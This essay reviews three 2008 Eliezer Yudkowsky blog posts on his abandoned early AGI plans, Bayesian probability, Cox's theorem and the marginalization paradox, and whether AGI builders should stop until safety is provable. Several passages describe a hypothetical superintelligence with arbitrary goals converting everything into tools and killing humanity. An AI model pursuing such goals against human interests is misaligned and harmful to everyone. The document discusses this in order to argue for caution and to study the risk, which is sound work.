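# Yudkowsky's "My Bayesian Enlightenment," "The Level Above Mine" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly"

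## The three posts and the mistake they look back on

In late September and early October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published *The Level Above Mine*, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* and *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, three autobiographical blog posts that explain how he came to reject his early plans for building a machine more intelligent than any human. He was twenty-nine and had never gone to college. He had taught himself what he knew of mathematics, AI and psychology, and he worked as a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2008 he believed that the design he had favoured in 1997 would have wiped out humanity if anyone had managed to build it.

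Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do. The Singularity is the expected runaway growth of machine intelligence once machines can improve their own design. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's early name for a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. "Friendly" refers to the AI's goals, not its manners. He had set out the idea in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a 2001 document on how to design a benevolent AI, but many of his later readers had not seen it. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, complained under Yudkowsky's (2008) *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that hundreds of posts discussed Friendly AI and none explained the term. Yudkowsky replied with links to older documents.

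Bayes's rule is the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis according to how strongly each hypothesis predicted the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it is P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the two seem equally likely. It lands heads. A two-headed coin does that every time and a fair one half the time, so the odds that the coin is two-headed shift from 1:1 to 2:1, and the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Bayesian statisticians read that 2/3 as a degree of belief about this one coin. Frequentists use "probability" only for long-run frequencies, so they would not assign one to this coin, which either is two-headed or is not. If someone had drawn it from a bag in which half the coins were two-headed, a frequentist would also calculate 2/3. Both schools accept the theorem but disagree about where it can be applied.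 Yudkowsky often uses the word "updating", which means changing one's beliefs, and the plans that rest on them, in response to evidence.

### Publication

All three posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. They later moved to LessWrong, the community site he founded in 2009, and in 2015 MIRI published them in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a long collection of his posts. *The Level Above Mine* came out on 26 September 2008. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* followed on 30 September, according to its LessWrong rerun, and *My Bayesian Enlightenment* on 5 October, according to its own rerun (MinibearRex, 2012).

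The book's sequence keeps this order but leaves out two posts about differences in ability that separated *The Level Above Mine* from *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* on the blog. The first was *Competent Elites*, and the second, *Above-Average AI Scientists*, opens with a warning that anyone who disliked the last two posts should skip it. Without them, the book's readers go straight from Yudkowsky's ranking of himself to his confession of error. *Beyond the Reach of God*, about a universe in which nobody steps in to prevent disaster, came out on 4 October, the day before *My Bayesian Enlightenment*. It also comes just before that post in the contents list for *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, the part of the book that collects these memoirs. An older list of the same name on the LessWrong Wiki omits *Beyond the Reach of God* and has eleven posts where the book has twelve. This section's three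 posts are chapters 300, 301 and 303 of the book, according to the notes of the 2016 *Rationality Reading Group*.

The wording changed little between the blog and the book. In the book's text, available on the website Read the Sequences, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* replaces "Singularity" with "intelligence explosion", except where Yudkowsky had written that the Singularity would be too smart to go wrong. An explosion cannot be smart, so the book has "the resultant AI" there. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another chapter of the sequence, "MIRI" replaces "The Singularity Institute" in a slogan from 2001, when no organisation called MIRI existed. These changes don't affect the argument, but they matter to anyone using the book as a historical record, because the vocabulary is newer than the events.

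### What Eliezer1997 argued

Yudkowsky labels his earlier selves by year, as in "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001." He has elsewhere told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a post from the same series, describes Eliezer1997's main error, and the three posts make little sense to a reader who doesn't know about that error.

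The young Yudkowsky wanted to prove that building a superintelligence, a mind far beyond the human level, was the right thing to do. He began by admitting that he did not know whether life has any meaning. Let p be the probability that it does. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome has a utility (a numerical value) of zero. The expected utility of an action is then p times its value in a meaningful world, plus (1 − p) times zero. The last term is the same for every action, so one should act as if life has meaning, however small p is. He did not know what that meaning was either. Humans had argued about it for 2,500 years without settling it, so he concluded that the question was probably too hard for them and that a superintelligence should be built to answer it.

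He had a reply to anyone who feared that the machine would kill everybody. He argued that they must believe either that killing everybody is right, which there seemed to be no reason to think, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine can't be wrong.

The arithmetic is sound, because a term that is equal for all options drops out of a comparison. Yudkowsky came to reject the description of the case that drops out. He had been thinking of utility as a kind of stuff that a meaningful universe contains and a meaningless one lacks. But only differences in utility guide choice, so the cancellation works just as well if every outcome is worth 100. The case that cancels is therefore the one in which no outcome is better than any other, which is a much stranger condition than a universe without a built-in purpose. A person who is quite sure the universe has no purpose may still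 strongly prefer not to die.

His other confusion did more damage. Eliezer1997 took "right" to mean whatever would compel any mind that worked it out, so he thought either morality binds every mind or there is no morality at all. He missed that some things could matter a great deal to human beings even if no logical argument would make an arbitrary mind care about them. If so, a superintelligence has no reason to spare anyone, even though the people it kills lose something that matters.

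An example with invented numbers shows why the omission matters. Suppose building the machine is worth +100 if a universal morality exists, because the machine will discover and obey it; 0 if nothing matters to anyone; and −100 if human values are real to humans but bind nobody else. Suppose also that these cases have probabilities of 10, 60 and 30 per cent. The second case contributes nothing to the total, as Eliezer1997 said, but the first contributes +10 and the third −30, so the plan is a bad one. The decision depends on how likely the first case is compared with the third, a ratio he never tried to estimate because he had not noticed the third case. His dilemma for the critics fails for the same reason, since a critic can hold both that extinction would be terrible and that the machine would not care.

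One participant in the *Rationality Reading Group* put the objection more bluntly, arguing that needing a meaning of life to get somewhere does not show that there is one. The participant added that if "meaning" turns out to be an incoherent idea, people still have preferences and still face the problem of satisfying them.

Eliezer1997 had heard the standard philosophical objection that an "ought" can only follow from another "ought". He answered that the same reasoning would prove that nothing exists, since every real thing must come from some other real thing. He grouped morality with consciousness and existence as three linked "hard problems", guessed that solving them required new physics, perhaps involving time loops, and left all three to the future superintelligence. In 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can make clever plans around the holes in their own understanding. Because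 Eliezer1997 thought he had proved that the meaningless case could be ignored, he had seen no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence".

All of this is a reconstruction. Yudkowsky quotes no document from 1997, says he does not trust how he has pieced the old argument together, and asks readers not to make him look at his old writings because it is too painful. His restated argument may be tidier or sillier than the one he held.

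### From 1996 to late 2002

The argument rested on an older belief. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls meeting the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and knowing at once that he would spend his life bringing one about. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought this was just another adult playing down intelligence. He reasoned that his own ethics had taken intelligence to work out, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee, so a vastly greater intelligence would surely have a vastly better morality. He concluded that only speed mattered, and until 2000 his strategy was to get any superintelligence as fast as possible by every method at once, in something like an open-source Manhattan Project.

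In 2000 Yudkowsky had a doubt that he wrongly treated as a detail. As he tells it in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He could have dismissed this on his own premises, because if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences is not right either. But people with such preferences would have a motive to oppose his project, and he hated the thought of a fight over the Singularity. He also felt that he owed something to Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's first funder, who would presumably rather live. So he began to work out how to write a fallback morality into a machine, and for the first time he had to think about morality in enough detail to program it.

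This was the start of Friendly AI, but it hardly changed his plans. Eliezer2001 treated it as insurance against "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He could grant a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, later 20 per cent, and each time adjust his reasons for doing what he already meant to do. He dropped the open-source project, but the institute was still going to start coding as soon as it had the money. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action* he blames how gradually he changed his mind, since no single shock was large enough to make him reconsider the whole plan. He had given up the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous, and that alone should have stopped him.

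According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, an unfinished science-fiction story finally led Yudkowsky to abandon his old view. In 2002 he had been writing a paper on the structure of general intelligence, contrasting human foresight with natural selection, which has none. An acquaintance, Emil Gilliam, remarked that Yudkowsky's picture of AI looked a lot like his picture of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could probably not build anything more alien because they would not understand it. The story involved an imaginary physical effect that forced a certain outcome to occur. If it forced C to happen, it also forced B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. This gave him a third thing that steered events, besides minds and evolution. He generalised from the three to what he called an optimization process, anything that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

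In those terms, an AI is a machine with a model that connects possible actions to their outcomes and a utility function that ranks those outcomes. The model determines how well the AI steers, while the utility function sets the direction and can be anything a programmer chooses. Better steering therefore doesn't make an AI kinder, so the 1996 belief had lost its support. Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". He does not explain why, but presumably a machine that has yet to learn its purpose keeps collecting things that would be useful for any purpose.

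Some readers were unimpressed. One had always thought of AI in terms of equations and algorithms and could not see why the insight mattered. Another, Roko, objected that many minds, including his own, are not optimizers of this kind, and that a neat formalism is a poor reason to build such a machine. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximize expected utility but said that the insight stood. He was right that it stood as a refutation of his younger self. Eliezer1996 had claimed that superintelligence must bring morality with it, and a single possible design that steers powerfully towards a worthless end is enough to disprove that claim, even if other minds work differently.

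In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that in late 2002 he saw what the old proposals would have done, realized he had not been updating for six years, and decided to stop what he was doing.

### How far to trust the dates

Yudkowsky's account of how his ideas developed is coherent, but the dates are much less certain, as he says himself. He writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he remembers the important events but is not sure of their order, "let alone what year", and that people who were there have already corrected him once. A commenter under that post thought that most of it had happened about a year earlier than in Yudkowsky's account, and remembered intense relief when his document on Friendly AI appeared in late 2000 or early 2001. The two memories can both be right, because an onlooker would have noticed when Yudkowsky admitted the problem in public, and by his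 own account he kept his plans intact for another year or more. The LessWrong Wiki dates the final realization to 2003. Under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader called Dynamically Linked cited a message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, which defends the institute's focus on AI because "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The reader could not tell whether it came before or after the change of heart.

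The most important gap is that Yudkowsky does not know whether he read *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, a treatise by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, before or after the day he recognised his folly. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* gives the book a large part in the story, but it could have led to that realization only if he read it first. He admits in the post that he is unsure of the order, and says that he remembers why things happened to him better than when. The post can be read either way. He describes coming to Jaynes "having looked back on my mistakes", which suggests that he had already had the realization. A few paragraphs later he writes "So I called a full stop", as though the book had led him to it.

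## Probability theory as law in "My Bayesian Enlightenment"

The book version of *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, on Read the Sequences, opens with a riddle about a mathematician's children. Yudkowsky uses it to explain how he learned he was a Bayesian. He says the enlightenment of the title came later, from Jaynes, and changed what he would accept as a design for an AI.

### The two-children puzzle

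In the usual form of the riddle, a mathematician tells you that she has two children. You ask whether at least one is a boy, and she says yes. What is the probability that both are boys? With the elder child listed first, the four equally likely possibilities are boy–boy, boy–girl, girl–boy and girl–girl. Her answer rules out girl–girl. One of the remaining three has two boys, so the probability is 1/3.

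Yudkowsky heard a garbled form in which nobody asks her anything. She simply remarks that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. A mother of one boy and one girl now has a choice, because she could just as truthfully say that at least one is a girl. Let q be the probability that she mentions the boy, and suppose that a mother of two boys always makes the remark. Bayes's rule gives

P(two boys | remark) = (1/4) / (1/4 + q/2) = 1/(1 + 2q).

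Yudkowsky saw no reason for her to favour boys, so he took q = 1/2 and got an answer of 1/2. If q = 1, she mentions a girl only when she has no boys, and the answer is 1/3 again.

Someone told Yudkowsky that 1/2 was the Bayesian answer and that orthodox statistics gave 1/3, because the probability of her remark could not be known and was too subjective to guess. He replied that the orthodox answer relied on a guess too, because it implicitly assumed that probability was 1. He was astonished that non-Bayesian statistics could exist.

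Many commenters objected that q = 1/2 is an assumption. One pointed out that the mother might come from a culture that prizes sons, which would push q towards 1. Others asked why she had only two possible remarks, when a mother of one boy and one girl would normally just say so. Allowing other remarks need not change the answer. If a mother of two boys makes the remark with probability r instead of always, the answer becomes 1/(1 + 2q/r), which depends only on the ratio of q to r. Even if both are tiny, the answer is still 1/2 as long as a mother of two boys is twice as likely to make the remark as a mother of one of each. But nothing in the riddle establishes that ratio. One reader wrote a simulation that gave 1/3 and concluded that something was wrong with the Bayesian reasoning. A year later, another reader found that the program mistakenly had mothers of two girls claim to have a boy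 too.

A more serious objection was that the other speaker had not stated frequentism but had simply made a mistake. One commenter pointed out that both answers can be read as frequencies. Among 100 typical two-child families, 75 have at least one boy and 25 have two, which gives 1/3. Those families contain 100 boys, of whom 50 have a brother, which gives 1/2. A competent frequentist would therefore ask how the information had come about, just as Yudkowsky did. The riddle shows that the way one learns something is part of the evidence, but it doesn't distinguish Bayesians from frequentists.

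### From a tool to a law

Yudkowsky says this discovery changed little. Bayes's rule seemed obvious to him, and Eliezer2001 treated it as "a really neat tool". He was collecting techniques and algorithms for building an AI, and did not think intelligence had mathematical laws.

Yudkowsky then came across a web page, made from slides about behavioural economics, that described the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. These psychologists compared people's judgments with the answers from probability theory and catalogued the systematic errors. One result startled him so much that he wrote to ask whether the experiment was real, and the page's author sent him a scan of a 1973 paper. Emil Gilliam, annoyed that Yudkowsky read only what was online, bought him the standard collection, *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. The research used Bayes as its gold standard, and it persuaded Yudkowsky that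 ordinary scientific good sense was not strict enough.

Gilliam, commenting under the post, dated his annoyance to 2002–2003. If his memory is right and the post tells these episodes in order, Yudkowsky probably read Jaynes around the time he recognised his folly, or afterwards. The book would then have explained a mistake he had already noticed.

Yudkowsky found that Jaynes presented probability theory as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox". Jaynes would solve a problem in several ways and reach the same answer each time. When others had reached a different answer, he would find the step where they had gone wrong.

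Yudkowsky explained the distinction between tools and laws more fully ten years later, in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). Every maze has a shortest path, even if nobody inside can tell which turns lie on it. The rule of keeping one hand on the left wall is a tool, and it may be the best one for a walker without a map. But knowing that a shortest path exists lets the walker ask how much longer the left-hand route is and whether a better method might exist. Likewise, no heat engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than Carnot's ideal engine. Nobody can build that engine, but engineers who know about it know where to look for waste.

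The corresponding fact for probability is that no other way of updating has a higher expected score than Bayes's rule. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what turned out to be true. In the children puzzle with q = 1/2, a forecaster who answers 1/2 scores ln(1/2), about −0.693. One who answers 1/3 scores ln(1/3) half the time and ln(2/3) the other half, averaging about −0.752. The difference of 0.059 measures how far the approximation is from the exact answer, and it is the same whatever method produced the 1/3.

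The commenter Will Pearson thought this ideal was useless to anyone with limited time, since a person could starve while calculating the most nutritious thing to eat. Phil Goetz gave an example from his work on predicting what newly sequenced genes do. The exact probability of A, B and C together is P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B). The last term was hard to compute, so the method he had presented that morning used P(C|A) instead. Yudkowsky had written that any such compromise would do "less than optimal", even if it was necessary. Goetz replied that it is better to compute a suboptimal answer when the optimal one can't be computed.

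Goetz is right, and Yudkowsky had already granted that the compromise might be necessary. The law is still useful in this example, because the exact formula shows that the shortcut leaves out any connection between B and C once A is known. Goetz's colleagues accepted the shortcut because they did not expect B and C to be correlated. But probability theory alone does not tell anyone how much computation a better answer is worth. It is also not always safe to imitate the ideal one step at a time. In the 2018 essay, a walker who is following the left wall and takes a single turn that lies on the shortest path may end up circling an island of walls forever.

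The writer David Chapman, whose exchange with others on Twitter prompted that essay, regarded rationality as a bag of tricks that suit different situations. He suggested that the real disagreement might be over whether it is good to have an ideal that nobody can reach, even in principle. Yudkowsky answered that the shortest path exists whether or not anyone makes it their ideal. That seems right about mazes, but for reasoning it depends on whether probability theory is the only consistent way to handle uncertainty, a claim for which Jaynes relied on a theorem.

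### Cox's theorem and its gaps

The physicist Richard Cox published the theorem in 1946. Jaynes introduced it with an imaginary robot that reasons about statements that are either true or false. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) summarizes his requirements for the robot. It must express each degree of plausibility as a real number. Its judgments must move in the direction common sense suggests, and a small change in the evidence must make only a small change in plausibility. It must also be consistent, which means that it uses everything it knows, reaches the same result whatever order it considers statements in, and always assigns the same plausibilities when it has the same knowledge.

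Cox assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and on the plausibility of A once B is granted. Call the function that combines these two numbers F. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. A third statement can join the first two in either of two groupings, and both must give the same result, so

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

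Multiplication has this property. Cox proved that any sufficiently smooth F with the property becomes multiplication when the scale of plausibility is suitably relabelled. A similar argument shows that the plausibility of "not A" can be written as 1 minus that of A. Since "A and B" is the same statement as "B and A", the multiplication rule gives P(B) × P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A), and dividing by P(B) gives Bayes's rule.

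Larry D'Anna, a commenter, said he knew of no version of the theorem whose full technical statement came close to "inviolable on pain of paradox". He called Jaynes's first two chapters "absolutely, wretchedly awful", complaining that they contained technical mistakes and hidden assumptions, misdescribed opponents and muddled the discussion of Gödel. Two other commenters agreed that Jaynes's attacks on mainstream mathematics were needless and had put them off.

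The literature supported D'Anna on the hidden assumptions. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's 1999 paper *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* describes a world with twelve possible states and a set of beliefs about it. The beliefs meet Cox's conditions, and F is perfectly smooth. Some of the beliefs fix F(3/5, 5/11) at 3/11 and F(5/11, 11/19) at 5/19. The three numbers 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 then combine to 3/19 when grouped one way and to (3 − δ)/19 when grouped the other way, where δ is a very small number that Halpern built into one part of the system. Since grouping never changes a product, no relabelling can turn this F into multiplication. Cox's argument about grouping covers only the combinations of numbers that the robot's statements produce, and a finite world has only finitely many of those.

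The usual repair is to assume that the possible combinations leave no gaps, which requires infinitely many statements. Terenin and Draper observe that the theorem then doesn't cover a roll of two dice. They also state that Jaynes's proof is incorrect as written. In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern conceded that Cox had noticed the problem and had assumed the grouping rule for all numbers, but thought this assumption so strong that it made matters worse.

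Better repairs exist. Halpern himself suggested requiring the same F in every possible world instead of in one, and thought Jaynes had this in mind. Terenin and Draper replace the no-gaps assumption with a requirement that the rules still work if the same event happens again, and their version covers dice. Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) starts from four different requirements, including that irrelevant information must not change a plausibility. It does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, but still arrives at probability theory for finite problems.

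People can reject the requirements themselves. Real numbers make any two beliefs comparable, so that one must be at least as strong as the other, and some theories of evidence use intervals to avoid this. According to Halpern, Jaynes admitted in an appendix that a system in which some plausibilities cannot be ranked might be a reasonable alternative. But Halpern did not want anyone to abandon probability, which he thought had many other justifications. One is Bruno de Finetti's argument from betting, which applies to Halpern's own example. Someone who sells bets at the prices implied by the beliefs in that example will value the same outcome at 3/19 when calculating one way and at (3 − δ)/19 when calculating another, and a bookmaker can profit from the difference.

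So D'Anna was right about the book, but Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the subject. The simplified version of the theorem remains popular. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) and *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), which is about legal proof, both present probability as the only way to extend logic to uncertain matters.

### The answer depends on where you start

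Cox's theorem governs how plausibilities combine, but it does not supply the ones you begin with. In the children puzzle it leads to 1/(1 + 2q) without determining q, the probability that a mother of one boy and one girl mentions the boy. Van Horn's theorem fixes actual numbers by counting the possibilities that the premises allow, but someone still has to decide what the premises are. If the premise is only that at least one child is a boy, three possibilities remain and the answer is 1/3. If the premise adds that a mother of one of each tosses a coin to decide which child to mention, two of the four remaining possibilities have two boys, so the answer is 1/2.

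Jaynes hoped to remove this freedom. He held that each state of information, including complete ignorance, has one correct prior (the probabilities one holds before seeing the data). But a prior for complete ignorance often spreads belief evenly over an infinite range, so the total probability is infinite instead of 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper, and in 1972 Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid showed that it can produce contradictions.

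In one of their examples, X and Y are random waiting times for two kinds of event. The first kind happens θ times as often as the second, and an analyst wants to know θ. She has an ordinary prior for θ but knows nothing about the underlying rate, so she gives the rate an improper prior. In the calculation in *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017), she uses both waiting times and finds that her conclusion depends only on their ratio, z = Y/X. Her probability for each θ is proportional to her prior for it times θ/(θ + z)³. A colleague sees that only z matters and starts from z alone. His result, given in *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018), has (θ + z)² in place of (θ + z)³. Suppose θ must be 1 or 3, both seem equally likely at first, and z = 1. The analyst then gives θ = 1 a probability of 8/11, or 73 per cent, while her colleague gives it 4/7, or 57 per cent.

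This is the marginalization paradox. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, reports that Jaynes thought it had done more damage to scientific inference than any other paradox, and fought it for decades. Jaynes answered that an improper prior has meaning only as the limit of a series of proper ones, and that a careful calculation would show that the two analysts were using different prior information. Proper priors never produce the paradox, so it does not affect the rules Cox derived. But Wallstrom points out that the limit can be taken in more than one way. Jaynes required the approximation to become good for each fixed set of data. In a bad case, it becomes good only for data the analyst would almost never see. If it must instead be good on average over the data she expects, the paradox disappears, but for most of the harder problems no such limit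 seems to exist. Wallstrom concludes that the paradox remains a serious challenge to the idea that each state of information has one right prior.

This matters for the lesson Yudkowsky drew, that Jaynes offered "Not an answer, but the answer". Two people who share all their premises must agree, but Jaynes never fully established that they must share their premises. He fell short in problems where people had only symmetry to go on.

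### From statistics to AI design

Yudkowsky applied this idea to AI. As he saw it, frequentists invented a new method whenever one seemed like a good idea, and the methods did not agree. The people he knew who wanted to build an AGI treated Friendliness the same way. They often made up a plan on the spot when he asked for one, and no two plans matched. If they said they couldn't see why a plan would fail, he took that as a sign of their own ignorance, and he realized that his own plans had been no better founded. He thought he would need to understand Friendly AI as well as Jaynes understood probability before he could even imagine trying to build one and surviving.

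Yudkowsky found the rule he wanted in Ursula K. Le Guin's fantasy novel *The Farthest Shore*, where one character advises another never to do something because it seems good, and to do only what he must do and "cannot do in any other way". From then on, Yudkowsky would accept a design only if he understood it well enough to see that it could not be otherwise. None of his old theories came close to meeting this standard, so he threw them out, despite the harm the delay might do if less careful people carried on. He began studying probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to a mind that can reason about and rewrite itself.

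The analogy needs a result about goals to match Cox's theorem about beliefs, and the closest candidates are coherence theorems. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* explains them with an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will keep paying for taxis and end up where they started. Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an agent that avoids such waste will act as if it were maximizing the expected value of a consistent utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes this in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else pursue strategies that are worse by its own preferences.

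Even if Yudkowsky won that dispute, he would still lack a way to derive the right goals. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), notes that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A traveller who flies out and then pays to fly home ends up where she began, but she hasn't been cheated if she wanted the trip. Coherence limits the form of a set of goals but leaves their content open, much as Cox's theorem leaves q open. A machine that turned the world into computers with no programs to run could be perfectly coherent. To derive the right goals, Yudkowsky would have had to define what people value as precisely as Cox defined consistency, and he doesn't suggest in the post how to do that.

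The maxim also fails to distinguish a unique answer from a unique method. Jaynes impressed Yudkowsky by reaching one answer in several ways, so even Yudkowsky's model case involved more than one method. Engineers can prove that each of several different bridges will stand. A proof that a design is safe would likewise be enough, without showing that every other design fails.

Goetz used the history of science to challenge the maxim. He asked Yudkowsky to name ten or twenty scientists who had succeeded by following it, and said he would be surprised if, outside mathematics, it had produced more than one important discovery for every twenty made by breaking it. Ben Jones answered that this record reflects how much science has owed to luck. He argued that scientists can tinker until something odd turns up, as Fleming did with penicillin, but that nobody will create a Friendly AI by accident while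 writing a web browser, and that one wrong step in AI may kill everyone.

Jones's reply explains why someone might need a stricter method but gives no reason to expect that the method will work. Goetz's low estimate is still the best evidence either of them offered on that question. The estimate counts for less if the maxim is a test to apply before switching a machine on, as Yudkowsky words his resolution about designs, because a researcher can find an idea by luck and check it rigorously afterwards.

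Yudkowsky's own evidence for the value of precision comes from reading *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Before that he had been thinking about nonmonotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, as when we conclude that a bird can fly and then learn that it is a penguin. After reading Pearl, he could imagine how much time he would have wasted on special cases and improvised systems, and he measured the time he imagined saving in "wasted careers". But Pearl had already done the work, so the example shows that a good theory is worth having once it exists, not that one should wait for it. Pearl's book is also largely about making probability computable by working out which things can be treated as independent, and Goetz's shortcut with the genes is a small example of that.

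Yudkowsky adds that saying something precisely is not the same as saying it formally or inventing a new logic for it. For example, the algebra in the argument made by his earlier self, Eliezer1997, was correct, but he had never said what "meaning" was. The man who answered 1/3 also had a formal method, counting the cases that remain, but never asked why the mathematician had spoken.

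## The argument for stopping in "The Magnitude of His Own Folly"

Yudkowsky took from Jaynes a strict standard for how well someone must understand an AI design before building it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he argues that anyone who can't meet such a standard should stop, even if less careful people carry on.

### What he confesses

In late 2002, Yudkowsky realized that Eliezer1997's proposals would have been fatal, but only to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything definite.

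The post opens with a would-be AGI builder whom Yudkowsky had persuaded to take Friendly AI seriously. The man had been relying on evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions and keep the ones that score best, and Yudkowsky convinced him that no scoring rule would make the result safe. The man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky thought this lament was too flattering, because it made the man seem important when he should have felt small.

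He also rejected the comforting answer that he had never come close to disaster because he had no code to run. He compares himself to a man who intends to build a gun, load it, put it to his own head and pull the trigger. The man is alive only because he hasn't finished the gun, which is no credit to his judgment. Both answers are about how near the disaster was, but Yudkowsky's fault lay in the plan, which was equally bad however close he came to carrying it out.

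Stopping meant saying "I'm not ready to write code", and Yudkowsky thought few admissions lowered an AGI researcher's status more. People at AGI conferences respected working code, or at least a startup that would write some once it had money. They had a recognized role for people who said they knew how to build AGI and for people who had settled for narrower AI because they didn't, but none for someone who meant to build AGI, could not yet do it because he did not know X, and was trying to find out X. Yudkowsky challenged readers to name another such person. Ben Goertzel, who led an AGI project called OpenCogPrime, answered that this was theoretical research, which made up a fair share of academic AI. Yudkowsky replied that the theorists he knew of no longer expected to code an AGI at the end of it.

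When a commenter asked how his failures had affected him, Yudkowsky answered that he now held ideas to a higher standard, had not yet written any code, spent his time on theory, and had recently begun preparing for someone else to take over from him. He had postponed building but still intended to do it.

### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

Yudkowsky noticed the problem of Friendly AI in 2000 but took two more years to stop because, he says, he did not feel that failure was possible. He compares himself to teenagers who know that car accidents kill people but don't bother with seat belts. He always wore his seat belt, but he believed that the future was indestructible. He could accept that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, yet he assumed that if humanity survived, the Singularity would come and would be too intelligent to go wrong. He had missed that "Nature was allowed to kill me,"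 meaning that a person can follow the rules of science, mean well and have a good argument for every step, and still die of the result.

Yudkowsky suspects that other AGI researchers have the same blind spot. They can easily picture a headline announcing that a rival has built AGI first, or a company running out of money, but find it harder to imagine their own mistake killing six billion people. He concedes that it is "unsafe to say what other people are thinking". Even if he is right about their motives, a researcher whose fear of losing the race comes from vanity may still be correct that losing it would be a disaster.

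The argument has three premises. One is that the best project can still be unsafe, because the difficulty of the problem does not depend on how badly everyone else is doing. Yudkowsky says he was "not being graded on a curve".

He also holds that safe designs are a very small target among all possible designs, so a designer who sees no flaw has learned little. Suppose one design in a thousand is safe, and a designer checking an unsafe one overlooks the flaw half the time. If she finds nothing wrong, Bayes's rule raises the probability that her design is safe from 0.1 per cent to only 0.2 per cent. To reach even odds, she would have to miss a fatal flaw only about once in a thousand times. Yudkowsky complains that people told him they did not know their plans couldn't work, as though he had to prove that they would not win the lottery.

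Finally, someone who doesn't know the rules can't work out how much harm that ignorance will do. Eliezer2001 had allowed for the risk of a fundamental mistake and argued that it was worth taking. But he estimated the risk using the same picture of AI that contained the mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that only one policy could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He writes that there are many clever arguments for stepping on ground that may hide a landmine, but that they sound less clever after it explodes.

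The argument depends mainly on the premise about the small target, which Yudkowsky asserts in the post without defending. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter, gave a reason under the post: human morality is so complicated that an AI would not come to share it by chance. A later commenter, homunq, replied that intelligence is a hard target too. He expected researchers to build a series of AIs with IQs of 10, 20, 30 and so on, and to learn from the unstable ones, so that they would have many minor accidents before a fatal one was possible. AI has advanced through a long series of weaker systems, as homunq expected, which gives builders better evidence than the mere absence of a visible flaw. But it doesn't establish that lessons from systems people can switch off will hold for the first one that they are unable to switch off.

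The last step of the argument also has a gap. The premises establish that going ahead is dangerous, but stopping is the right response only if it is safer. A man who stands still in a minefield is fairly safe because another man's misstep some way off won't kill him, but with AGI, anyone's misstep could kill everybody, including those who stopped.

### How certain is certain enough

Samantha Atkins, another commenter, asked whether a human could ever be 100 per cent certain that an AGI would not destroy humanity. She thought Yudkowsky had forbidden himself to proceed until he had done something impossible. He answered that he was not asking for a probability of 1, but for a precise definition of Friendliness and a mathematical proof that the AI's initial state satisfied it, assuming the computer's transistors worked correctly. He also wanted a formal account of what the AI would do when it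 modified itself, including what it would try to prove before each change.

Even with such a proof, the hardware could misbehave, for example, or the definition could leave out something that people care about, in which case the proof would guarantee the wrong thing. When another commenter asked whether he wanted to be 99.9 or 99.99 per cent sure, Yudkowsky gave no figure, but said that nothing short of a proof would force anyone to think about the problem properly. This is a good reason to aim for a proof, but it does not settle when a team that fails to get one should launch anyway.

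Nesov argued that a plan known to have even a 1 per cent chance of success already counts as a design for Friendly AI, though maybe not a very good one, and that people should use it if doom were otherwise 99.9 per cent likely. But he doubted that anyone would ever know this about a plan, because a person who understood the problem well enough to justify the 1 per cent could probably go on to reach 99.

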